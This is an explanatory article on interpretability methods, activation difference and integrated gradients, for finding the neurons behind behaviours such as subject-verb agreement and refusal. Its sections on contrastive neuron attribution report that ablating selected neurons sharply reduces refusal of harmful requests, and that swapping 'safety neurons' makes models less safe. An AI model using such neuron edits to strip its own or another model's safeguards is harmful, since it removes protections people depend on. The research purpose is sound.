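# Activation difference versus integrated gradients for finding the neurons behind a model's behaviour

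## What it means to locate a behaviour in a model's neurons

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Almost all current language models are transformers, and much of a transformer's computation happens in layers called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), each containing thousands of simple units called neurons. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks produce their outputs, often want to know which neurons produce a particular behaviour, such as putting a plural verb after a plural subject or refusing to help with a crime. Knowing this would let them check how the model produces the behaviour, and might also let them weaken or strengthen it without retraining the model.

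Both methods give each neuron a score, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring neurons. Activation difference compares a neuron's average activity on prompts that elicit the behaviour with its average on prompts that do not, and it needs only ordinary runs of the model. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to the neuron along a path from a reference activation to the actual one. This takes many backward passes, which compute the gradients. Whether the selected neurons are the right ones depends on what counts as a neuron and what it means for a neuron to be responsible for a behaviour.

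### Neurons and what they write

A transformer keeps one long vector for each token of the text, the residual stream, and every layer works by adding to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step at layer $i$ as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the MLP, which works on each token's vector by itself. After the last layer the model converts the running sum into logits, one raw score for every token that could come next.

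The MLP has two stages. The first turns the vector it reads, $x$, into a list of hidden numbers, one per neuron; the number $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$. The second multiplies that list by a matrix, the down projection, to get a vector of the right size for the residual stream. Written out column by column, the multiplication is a weighted sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h(x) = \sum_j h_j(x)\, w_j$$

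Here $w_j$ is the $j$-th column of the down projection, the neuron's write vector. After training, $w_j$ stays the same and only $h_j$ changes from one text to the next, so the neuron can affect the rest of the model only by adding more or less of $w_j$. For this reason, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

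In older transformers $h_j$ was a simple nonlinear function of one weighted sum of the inputs. Most current models use a gated version with two weighted sums, multiplied together:

$$h_j(x) = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so SiLU is close to zero when its input is strongly negative and roughly equal to its input when the input is large and positive. The first factor therefore acts as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron with an open gate can add or subtract its write vector. Some researchers treat the two signs as separate "poles" of the neuron and describe each on its own.

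From here on, a neuron is one hidden unit of the MLP, read after the nonlinearity and before the down projection. Earlier work on circuits often used the coordinates of the MLP's output as its units instead. The nonlinearity acts on each $h_j$ separately, before the down projection mixes them, so the architecture makes the individual activations a "privileged basis". The output coordinates are not privileged in theory, because one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and have the same model. In practice they are somewhat special too, which Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes to Adam, the standard training algorithm. The activations are still far better units. On a test of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundredth as many activations as output coordinates to account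 for the same behaviour.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

Take the two sentence openings "The parents" and "The parent". A model that has learned English agreement should prefer "are" after the first and "is" after the second. The usual measure of that preference is a logit difference:

$$s(x) = \text{logit}_{\text{are}}(x) - \text{logit}_{\text{is}}(x)$$

A value of 3 means that the model gives "are" about twenty times the probability of "is", and a negative value means that it gives "is" the higher probability. A target score is a single number like this one, whose changes we hope to trace back to neurons. Arora and colleagues' test uses a benchmark with four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of openings for finding the neurons and 40 held-out pairs for checking them. Some templates put a second noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where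 the correct continuation is "does" even though the nearest noun is plural.

Refusal is harder to reduce to a choice between two words. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, measured it as a rate. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and counted the refusals with a keyword classifier. The count depends on the classifier's accuracy. When a rival steering method badly garbled the replies of two Qwen models, the classifier counted those replies as refusals.

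The choice between a score and a rate also affects which methods apply. Integrated gradients needs a measure that changes smoothly with the activations, such as a logit difference. The share of replies that contain a stock refusal phrase has no useful gradient, so using the method on refusal requires choosing a smooth substitute first. Activation difference needs only the two groups of prompts and no target score.

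### Changing neurons and watching the output

Neither measure alone links the behaviour to neurons. To do that, researchers overwrite a neuron's activation, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the behaviour changes. The size of the change depends on the replacement value.

Zero ablation sets $h_j$ to 0, which removes the write vector. Herring and colleagues multiply the activation by a number $m$, where $m=0$ ablates the neuron and values above 1 amplify it. But many neurons' activations are never near zero. If a neuron's activation is about 2 on every prompt, the later layers were trained with that constant contribution in place. Removing it may put the model into a state that never occurred in training, and the resulting damage may have little to do with agreement or refusal.

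Mean ablation avoids some of this by replacing the activation with its average over a dataset. The constant part survives and only the variation goes. Activation patching is more targeted still. It replaces the activation on prompt $x$ with the same neuron's activation on another prompt $x'$, and the effect is

$$s(x) - s\big(x;\ h_j \leftarrow h_j(x')\big)$$

With "The parents" as $x$ and "The parent" as $x'$, the patch changes only what depends on the number of the noun. This precision requires prompts that match word for word except at one point, which are easy to write for grammatical agreement but much harder to write for refusal.

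The same operations work on sets of neurons, and here researchers ask two things of a set $C$, usually called a circuit. Write $s(M)$ for the target score of the untouched model, $s(\varnothing)$ for the score after mean ablation of every neuron, $s(C)$ for the score after ablation of everything outside the circuit, and $s(\overline{C})$ for the score after ablation of the circuit itself. Averaged over the test prompts, the two measures are

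$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s(C)-s(\varnothing)}{s(M)-s(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{s(\overline{C})-s(\varnothing)}{s(M)-s(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, meaning that it can produce the full behaviour alone and the rest of the model can't produce any of it without the circuit. Lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and the fully ablated one 0.4. A circuit that scores 3.6 on its own has a faithfulness of (3.6 − 0.4)/(4.0 − 0.4), or about 0.89. If the model still scores 1.3 without the circuit, completeness is (1.3 − 0.4)/(4.0 − 0.4), or 0.25, so a quarter of the behaviour comes from outside the circuit. Faithfulness can also rise above 1, since the ablated remainder may include neurons that push towards the wrong verb.

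The two measures give different results when a model has spare neurons for the same behaviour. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) suggests that this can happen. It reports that two attribution methods shared only a small fraction of their top-ranked neurons, yet editing either selection made the models refuse. Herring and colleagues did not compute these ratios for their refusal neurons. They ablated the neurons and counted the remaining refusals, which is similar to measuring completeness but does not show whether the selected neurons could produce refusal by themselves.

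The neurons found for subject-verb agreement make sense to a human reader. Arora and colleagues inspected a circuit of 500 units for sentence openings like "The secretaries near the cars", where a unit is one neuron at one word. At the subject noun, they found middle-layer neurons that track grammatical number, including neuron 4140 of layer 17, which fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons were in the final layers and had more to do with the verb's form.

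### Why not test every neuron?

Activation patching measures the effect of one neuron directly, with no approximation, but patching every neuron in turn takes too many runs of the model to be practical. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 in all. Patching each neuron once on each of 300 prompts would take about 133 million runs, and more if each word position is patched separately.

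People have run sweeps of this size, but on very little text. *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, an online catalogue from Neuron Persona Library, added each neuron's write vector to the residual stream, once in each direction, and asked the model "Who are you?". This is steering rather than ablation, but it also intervenes on one neuron at a time. Including retries, the sweep took 1,891,603 replies, all to that one prompt.

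Even ablating every neuron one at a time can miss neurons that matter. If either of two neurons can supply the plural signal, ablating just one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Testing all pairs would catch this, but Qwen3-8B has about 98 billion pairs. That is too many to test, so researchers use methods such as activation difference and integrated gradients, which score every neuron at once with a modest number of passes per prompt. They then intervene on only the few top-ranked neurons. The ranking is an estimate and can be wrong.

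### Whether single neurons are sensible units

Both scores assume that it makes sense to rank neurons one by one. Much of the field doubted this for years, because single neurons often fire on inputs that seem to have nothing in common (polysemanticity). The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. If that is right, the neurons at the top of a ranking don't correspond to individual concepts. Many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express the activations as a larger set of features, each meant to represent a single concept.

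Cammarata reopened the argument in late 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. It proposed, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% more have two related jobs, but acknowledged that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts on every pass raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only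 2.9%.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined which outputs neurons promote as well as which inputs activate them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" when the text is about the Gospel writer and also when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. This connection is hard to see from the inputs alone. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but most of these had a recognisable connection to the fact. In their second post, steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

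The most direct reply came from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which took Goodfire's 2.9% allowance and asked how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within it. Larger models need a smaller share, from 37.9% down to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But they have so many more neurons that the number needed still goes up:

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
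|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's figure leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that runs on every token. With it included, the same model needs 12% of its active neurons and not 7.8%.

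Other objections concern what the neurons mean. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly tied to a concept are consistently polysemantic. It proposes ranges of activation as the unit instead of whole neurons, since different concepts tend to activate a neuron to different levels. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a friendlier response to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the results rest on and whether they would hold for gibberish or jailbreak attempts. Jailbreak attempts matter here because finding a model's refusal neurons involves giving it harmful prompts.

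A ranking method needs only a small set of neurons that changes the behaviour when someone intervenes on it, even if individual neurons have no single clear meaning. Small circuits are still possible in a model that uses 286,000 neurons per token, since that count covers everything the model uses to predict text, and Arora and colleagues could control subject-verb agreement with about a hundred. That circuit is presumably small partly because of the test. Mean ablation over near-identical sentences leaves in place whatever the sentences have in common, so the circuit has to supply only the difference between "parent" and "parents". Prompts for a behaviour like refusal differ in many ways at once, which gives a ranking method many more chances to pick up neurons that track something other than the behaviour.

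## The case for ranking neurons by activation difference

Activation difference suits behaviours such as refusal, which has no obvious target score because it can begin in dozens of ways. Researchers treat the ranking as a shortlist to test, since a large difference doesn't prove that a neuron causes the behaviour. The main example is contrastive neuron attribution (CNA), which Herring and colleagues used to find refusal neurons, but researchers have ranked neurons this way since at least 2021.

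### Ranking by class means

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed ranking neurons by activation difference as an alternative to using probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a word, such as its tense, from the model's activations. At the time, researchers usually ranked neurons by their importance to the probe. Antverg and Belinkov objected that a good probe can be accurate even with a poor ranking, and that a probe can pick up information the model never uses.

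Their own method, Probeless, needs only averages. Let $q(z)$ be the mean vector of activations over all words whose property has the value $z$, such as "singular". The vector of scores is

$$r = \sum_{z,z'} |q(z)-q(z')|$$

where the absolute value applies to each entry separately. For a property with two values, ranking by $r$ is the same as ranking by the absolute difference between two means.

Antverg and Belinkov tested Probeless mainly on M-BERT, an older multilingual model, and their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, not MLP hidden units. The coordinates Probeless chose were usually worse as input for a probe than those from two probe-based rankings. But Probeless did better than both when they altered the coordinates inside the model. They counted a change as a success if the predicted word kept its root and changed only in the property being tested. For tense,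 changing "makes" to "made" would count, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" would not. For grammatical number in Spanish, at layer 12, changing 80 coordinates from Probeless succeeded on 40% of predictions, while the better probe-based ranking reached 23% with 150 coordinates. Probeless also caused more unwanted errors than the other rankings, so some of its coordinates affected more than the intended property.

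Shifting coordinates from the average for one value towards the average for the other worked much better than setting them to zero, which did almost nothing. About 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 could be zeroed without affecting the output. For Spanish gender, shifting 50 coordinates succeeded on 37% of predictions, while zeroing 50 from the same ranking succeeded on none. But the size of each shift was proportional to the difference in means, which is also what Probeless ranks by. The coordinates it ranked highest were therefore shifted the most, which gave it an advantage over the other two rankings.

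Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied the same score to MLP neurons. For each of more than 100 properties of text, they looked for neurons that respond to it, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They mostly used the mean difference as a first filter before a slower search, but recommended it by itself when running time matters most. They also warned that the result depends on the negative examples. In a search for neurons that respond to politicians, for example, neurons that respond to any person will also score highly if the negative examples are random words. If the negative examples are the names of other people, neurons that respond to anything political will also score highly.

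### Comparing two versions of a model

One way around this problem is to keep the text the same and change the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared models before and after safety training in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024). They chose this approach partly because safety shows up in long, free-form replies, whereas existing methods for locating neurons suited tasks with a few fixed answer words.

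They started with three models of about 7 billion parameters. In each case the first version had learned to follow instructions and the second had also had safety training. One version wrote a reply to each prompt, and then both versions processed the same prompt and reply. The score of neuron $j$ is the root mean square of the difference between its activations in the two versions:

$$S_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{(1)}(t)-h_j^{(2)}(t)\right)^2}$$

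Here $t$ runs over all $N$ tokens of the replies. The differences are squared because, with a plain average, a neuron that rose on some tokens and fell on others could score near zero. Topic and wording can't explain a high score, because both versions processed identical text. The drawback is that the researcher needs both versions, and each neuron must mean the same thing in both. Chen and colleagues ensured this with a light form of training that rescales activations and leaves the original weights unchanged. They acknowledged that most real models go through full training, and that they didn't know how it affects these neurons.

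To test the ranking, they ran the less safe version and replaced the activations of its top 20,000 neurons (2.9% to 5.7% of all neurons, depending on the model) with those from the safer one. The patched models recovered over 90% of the safer version's performance on a safety score. Patching random neurons instead, with the same number taken from each layer, had no effect. The ranking was also stable, overlapping by more than 95% across five training runs that differed only in their random seeds.

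Chen and colleagues then repeated the search on models trained to be more helpful and found many of the same neurons. Copying the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons from the helpful model into the safe one made the safe model more helpful and less safe. Neurons can therefore affect safety more than randomly chosen ones do without being specific to safety.

### From whole layers to single neurons

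CNA's closest relative is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It works on the residual stream instead of neurons. Each training pair is one multiple-choice question with two different endings, the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the letter of the answer that doesn't. The steering vector at a layer is the average difference between the two residual streams at that letter:

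$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\left[r(p,c^+)-r(p,c^-)\right]$$

The two prompts in a pair differ by a single letter, so most unrelated influences cancel out. Computing $v$ takes only forward passes. When the model writes a reply, the researcher adds a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream at every token after the prompt.

Panickssery and colleagues tried this on seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat. One was corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. But the probability of a sycophantic answer, one that flatters the user's opinion, was 0.63 without steering and slightly lower whether the vector was added or subtracted. Large multiples of the vector also made the text worse, so they kept the multiples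 small.

Because the residual stream is a running sum, $v$ can be split into contributions from single neurons. If $\delta_j$ is the activation difference of neuron $j$ on the same prompts and at the same token, then

$$v = \sum_j \delta_j\, w_j + \Delta_{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\text{embedding}}$$

The sum covers all neurons up to the chosen layer. The last two terms are the differences in what attention wrote and in the vectors for the input token. CAA adds all of $v$, including thousands of small contributions. CNA changes only the neurons with the largest $\delta_j$. It ranks them without regard to the length of $w_j$, so a neuron with a smaller difference but a longer write vector can add more to $v$ than one ranked above it.

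### Why the difference in means might be the right quantity

There is also a theoretical reason to prefer the difference in mean activations to a trained probe. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) considers a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, not at right angles to it. Logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe, can then find a direction that separates the examples well but isn't the one for truth. The difference in means gives the right direction in this case. In the paper's experiments, probes based on it were about as accurate as trained ones, and their directions had more influence on the model's outputs.

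EleutherAI, a research group, has published a proof that goes further. Suppose that the later layers detect a concept through some linear function of the activations, $\eta(x)=\beta\cdot x+\alpha$, and that we don't know $\beta$. Our labels may also be slightly wrong, or may describe a concept that only resembles the model's own. The proof assumes only that $\eta$ predicts our labels better than the best constant guess would. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the mean activation vectors of the two classes. It follows that

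$$\beta\cdot\delta > 0$$

To see why, suppose that $\beta\cdot\delta$ were zero or negative. Then $\eta$ would be no higher on average for positive examples than for negative ones. For the usual measures of prediction error, a constant guess would do at least as well, which contradicts the assumption. A push along $\delta$ therefore always moves $\eta$ the right way. No other direction guarantees this, because any other direction has a part at right angles to $\delta$, and for some permitted $\beta$ that part has a large enough effect in the wrong direction to outweigh the rest. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same argument to justify steering models that process images.

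The guarantee holds for a push along the whole vector, but not for a push along only its largest entries. In a model with two neurons, where $\delta=(3,1)$ and $\beta=(-0.2,\,1)$, the product $\beta\cdot\delta$ is $-0.6+1=0.4$, so the full push works. The first neuron has the larger difference, but raising it alone moves $\eta$ the wrong way. If the model detects concepts linearly, the proof is a good argument for CAA. It gives much less support to CNA, which keeps only one neuron in a thousand, so the case for CNA depends on experiments.

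### How contrastive neuron attribution works

Herring and colleagues published CNA in May 2026. If the behaviour of interest is writing in rhyme, one contrast set might contain requests like "Write a rhyming verse about the sea", and the other might contain requests like "Write a paragraph about the sea".

The researcher runs the model once on each prompt and records the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token. At that point the model is about to produce the first word of its reply, and attention has had the chance to bring in information from the whole prompt. With $P^+$ and $P^-$ as the two sets, the score of neuron $j$ is

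$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{|P^+|}\sum_{x\in P^+}h_j(x)-\frac{1}{|P^-|}\sum_{x\in P^-}h_j(x)$$

CNA then puts the neurons of all layers into one list and keeps the 0.1% with the largest $|\delta_j|$. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total, so CNA would keep about 459. Suppose one neuron averages 2.1 on the requests for verse and 0.4 on the others, a difference of 1.7. A second averages −0.9 and 0.5, a difference of −1.4. A third averages 6.0 and 5.9, a difference of 0.1. The first two rank far above the third, although the third is the most active on both sets. Because of the absolute value, neurons whose activation falls for verse count as much as those whose activation rises.

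A neuron with very large activations can still get onto the list by accident. If it averages 60 on one set and 57 on the other, its difference of 3 is larger than that of either neuron above, although its activation has changed by only 5%. Herring and colleagues therefore run the model on varied prompts and exclude any neuron that is among the 0.1% most active on at least 80% of them. This removes the extreme cases, but the ranking still favours neurons with fairly large, noisy activations over neurons with smaller, steadier ones. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by dividing each neuron's difference by its standard deviation.

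The last step is to ablate or amplify the chosen neurons while the model generates text, and see whether the behaviour weakens or strengthens. Without this step, CNA would only identify neurons that activate differently on two kinds of prompt. Herring and colleagues also chose the 0.1% threshold empirically, because it reliably changed behaviour in models of every size they tried.

### Effects on refusal

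Their main experiments covered 16 models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Eight were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other eight were instruct versions of the same models, trained further to answer requests and refuse harmful ones. They selected neurons with one set of prompts and measured refusals on 100 others from a public benchmark.

When Herring and colleagues ablated the selected neurons, the average refusal rate across the eight instruct models fell from 87% to 27%. The relative drop ranged from 36% to 98%, and larger models did not always show larger drops. They summarise the result as a reduction of over 50%, but that is true of only six of the eight models, the exceptions being the 3-billion-parameter models of both families.

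These figures come from the keyword classifier. Herring and colleagues also had another language model grade the replies with a rubric that measures how fully a reply complies. This score rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models and 6% for the Llama models, although the keyword count had fallen by similar amounts in the two families, 67 percentage points for Qwen and 54 for Llama. Many of the Llama replies probably left out the stock refusal phrases but still gave the user nothing useful. In those models the selected neurons may have more to do with the wording of refusals than with whether the model complies.

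### Text quality compared with steering whole layers

Herring and colleagues' main argument for CNA is that it changes behaviour without damaging the model. They compared it with CAA at strengths ranging from no intervention to each method's maximum. They measured text quality as 1 minus the share of repeated word sequences in a reply, so a reply stuck in a loop scores close to 0.

At full strength, CNA's score was above 0.96 for all eight instruct models, while CAA's was below 0.60 for six of them. The models were also tested on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their average accuracy stayed within one point of normal under CNA at every strength, but dropped to nearly zero under CAA at full strength. That is well below what guessing would achieve, so the models were presumably no longer giving usable answers.

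This comparison makes CAA look worse than it has to. At a strength of 1, CNA zeroes the neurons, which is the most it can remove, while CAA adds a vector that can be as long as the researcher likes. Panickssery and colleagues kept their multiples small for this reason, and in their MMLU test the average probability of the right answer went from 0.63 to between 0.57 and 0.65. Herring and colleagues also report that CAA reduced refusals by a comparable amount at moderate strengths, and that its text quality collapsed only beyond about half strength. A fairer test would set both methods to the same reduction in refusals and then compare text quality. CNA might still do better, and it has the practical advantage of not needing a search for a safe strength.

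The quality score is also limited, because it detects loops but gives nearly full marks to a fluent reply full of mistakes. CNA does little damage to the text only when it removes activity. According to *Model Neuroscience*, Nous Research's own post about the method, amplifying the selected neurons still damages the text, and the team doesn't yet know why.

In the comparison with CAA, Herring and colleagues selected neurons with eight prompts of each kind instead of 100, and they say this is why the baseline refusal rates differ from those in the main experiment. But the baseline is the unmodified model's refusal rate, which can't depend on how they selected neurons. For the smallest Llama model it is 43% in one experiment and 90% in the other. Something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt format or the way the model sampled its replies. Refusals did fall by more than half in all eight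 models in this comparison, but it's hard to know how far to trust that result until someone explains the baselines.

### What the base models add

Herring and colleagues ran the same procedure on the eight base models. They found neurons with similar activation differences, mostly in the last layers as in the instruct versions, but ablating them had little effect on refusals. In the paper's examples, changing these neurons altered the topic or phrasing of a reply but never produced a refusal. They conclude that later training turns a structure that already distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones into a gate that controls refusal.

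The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Base models rarely refuse, so ablation has almost no refusals to remove. Their average refusal rate fell from 12% to 8% after ablation. The largest Qwen, the one base model that refused fairly often, fell from 35% to 21%. That 40% relative drop is larger than the drop in one of the instruct models in the main experiment. A better test is to amplify the neurons and see whether a base model starts refusing, but the published examples of this cover only one prompt and two models.

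The neurons themselves are also mostly different. Herring and colleagues checked two pairs of models and found that the base and instruct versions shared 17 and 28 of their top 200 refusal neurons. That is far more than chance would give, but most of the neurons they call a refusal gate were not in the top 200 before the extra training. If training reuses an existing structure, it does so more at the level of layers than of individual neurons.

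### The missing comparisons

Herring and colleagues took the idea of small circuits of neurons from Arora and colleagues, who find such circuits with gradients, but didn't compare CNA with any gradient method. So we can't tell from their results whether integrated gradients would have found a smaller set of neurons, or one with a larger effect.

They also didn't ablate random neurons. Zeroing a random 0.1% of a model's neurons would probably do very little, so I would not expect this control to overturn the main result. A stricter control would use neurons from the same layers with similarly large activations, and its result is harder to predict. Chen and colleagues matched their random neurons by layer, as did Feng and colleagues.

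Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, included random neurons in a much smaller experiment on a harmless behaviour. They wanted a chat character that keeps people at a distance, and wrote eight pairs of replies, one guarded and one eager. An invitation to meet again, for example, got "Maybe next week" in one version and "Yes, please!" in the other. They averaged each neuron's activation over the words of the reply, and their score includes the length of the write vector, which CNA leaves out:

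$$q_j = \frac{\lVert w_j\rVert}{m}\,\delta_j$$

Here $m$ is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. Chawla and Dhiman tried several high-scoring neurons and settled on neuron 7515 in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B. Three language models then rated the character's replies for distance on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which neuron had been changed. The average rating was about 1.1 for the unmodified model and 2.8 with the neuron's activation raised. Raising three random neurons in the same layer by an equivalent amount gave averages between 1.2 and 2.0. Without this comparison, Chawla and Dhiman would have credited the whole increase to neuron 7515.

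Besides making the character distant, this increase in the neuron's activation made it avoid answering what 9 times 6 is in two of three trials. With a slightly larger increase, it avoided the question in one of three. The unmodified model answered correctly every time. The results also depended heavily on the choice of contrast. In their first attempts, Chawla and Dhiman compared guarded replies with ordinary assistant replies, and the neurons they found either did little or made the character sound like a help desk.

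## The case for integrating gradients along a path

A neuron can respond strongly to a change of prompt but have little effect on the model's output. Supporters of integrated gradients (IG) therefore want to judge each neuron by its contribution to the output rather than by how much its activation changes. Suppose one neuron's activation is 2.0 higher on the prompt of interest than on a comparison prompt, and each unit of activation adds 0.05 to the target score. A second neuron's activation is only 0.3 higher, but each unit adds 1.2. Activation difference ranks the first neuron far above the second, although the first adds 0.10 to the target score and the second adds 0.36.

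The amount that the score gains per unit of activation is the gradient. A neuron adds $h_j w_j$ to the residual stream $r$, so

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j} = w_j\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial r}$$

A neuron's gradient is large if its write vector is long and points in a direction the later layers are sensitive to. Activation difference ignores both the vector's length and its direction. One backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron, so the simplest gradient-based score multiplies each neuron's change in activation by its gradient. But a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes around one point, and an activation can change a lot between two prompts.

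### Why one gradient is not enough

Take a target score that rises with a neuron's activation $c$ until $c$ reaches 1, and then stays flat:

$$s(c) = 1.5\,\min(c, 1)$$

If $c$ rises from 0 to 2, the score rises from 0 to 1.5, and this neuron is responsible for all of the increase. But the gradient at $c=2$ is 0, so multiplying the change in $c$ by that gradient gives the neuron no credit. Using the gradient at $c=0$, which is 1.5, gives 2 × 1.5 = 3, twice the true change in the score.

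Integrated gradients samples the gradient along the whole way. With four equal steps, the midpoints are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, where the gradients are 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.75, and the attribution is

$$2 \times \frac{1.5+1.5+0+0}{4} = 1.5$$

which is the true change. This flattening, or saturation, is common in neural networks. A probability close to 1 can hardly rise any further, for example, so its gradient is close to zero even for the neurons that pushed it there.

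Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used the same function without the factor of 1.5 to show what was wrong with plain gradients. They wanted to explain a network's prediction through its inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question. If $F$ is the network's output, $x$ the input and $x'$ a baseline, the integrated gradient for input variable $i$ is

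$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the variables move in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The baseline should contain no information. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black picture for images and replaced the word vectors with zeros for text. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a number of points along the line. They found that 20 to 300 points usually approximated the integral to within 5%, but they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

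### What the axioms require

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their formula from axioms because they could think of no experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of damaging the input. For example, if the prediction collapses when you blank out the highest-scoring pixels, those pixels may have been important, or the network may never have seen such a damaged image in training.

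Their sensitivity axiom has two parts. The first is that if the input and the baseline differ in only one variable and their outputs differ, that variable must receive some credit. Plain gradients fail this, as the saturation example shows. The second is that a variable must receive no credit if the output doesn't depend on it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this the dummy axiom. Activation difference fails a version of this axiom for neurons, because a neuron's activation can differ greatly even if nothing in the later layers depends on it.

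The implementation-invariance axiom requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. Training from different random starting points can produce different weights for the same function, and an explanation of the function shouldn't depend on which weights it produced. Gradients satisfy the axiom because they depend only on the function. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it because they pass finite differences back through the network one layer at a time, and the chain rule, which justifies this for gradients, doesn't hold for finite differences. The axiom doesn't single out integrated gradients, since SHAP, another popular attribution method, also satisfies it.

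This axiom is less useful for neurons than for inputs. A hidden neuron is part of the implementation, and two networks that compute the same function may have no neurons in common. For neurons, the axiom guarantees only that the gradient depends on the function the later layers compute, and not on how they compute it.

The completeness axiom matters more for finding neurons. It requires the attributions to add up to the whole change in output. To see why integrated gradients satisfies it, follow the output along the path:

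$$g(\alpha) = F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)$$

By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ is the sum of what each variable contributes at that point:

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating a slope gives the total change. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 therefore gives

$$F(x)-F(x') = g(1)-g(0) = \sum_i \text{IG}_i(x)$$

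If the output rises by 4.0, the attributions from integrated gradients sum to 4.0, with negative values for variables that pushed the output down. Researchers can use this property to check their computation. If the attributions don't add up to the change in output, they need more points along the path. The property is called completeness, but it is unrelated to circuit completeness, which measures how much behaviour survives ablation.

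The derivation works for any smooth path from $x'$ to $x$, so completeness alone doesn't justify the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues used a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a project among its participants. According to the theorem, only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and the second part of sensitivity. Linearity requires that the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions be the same weighted sum of their attributions. They then proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two variables with interchangeable roles and equal values.

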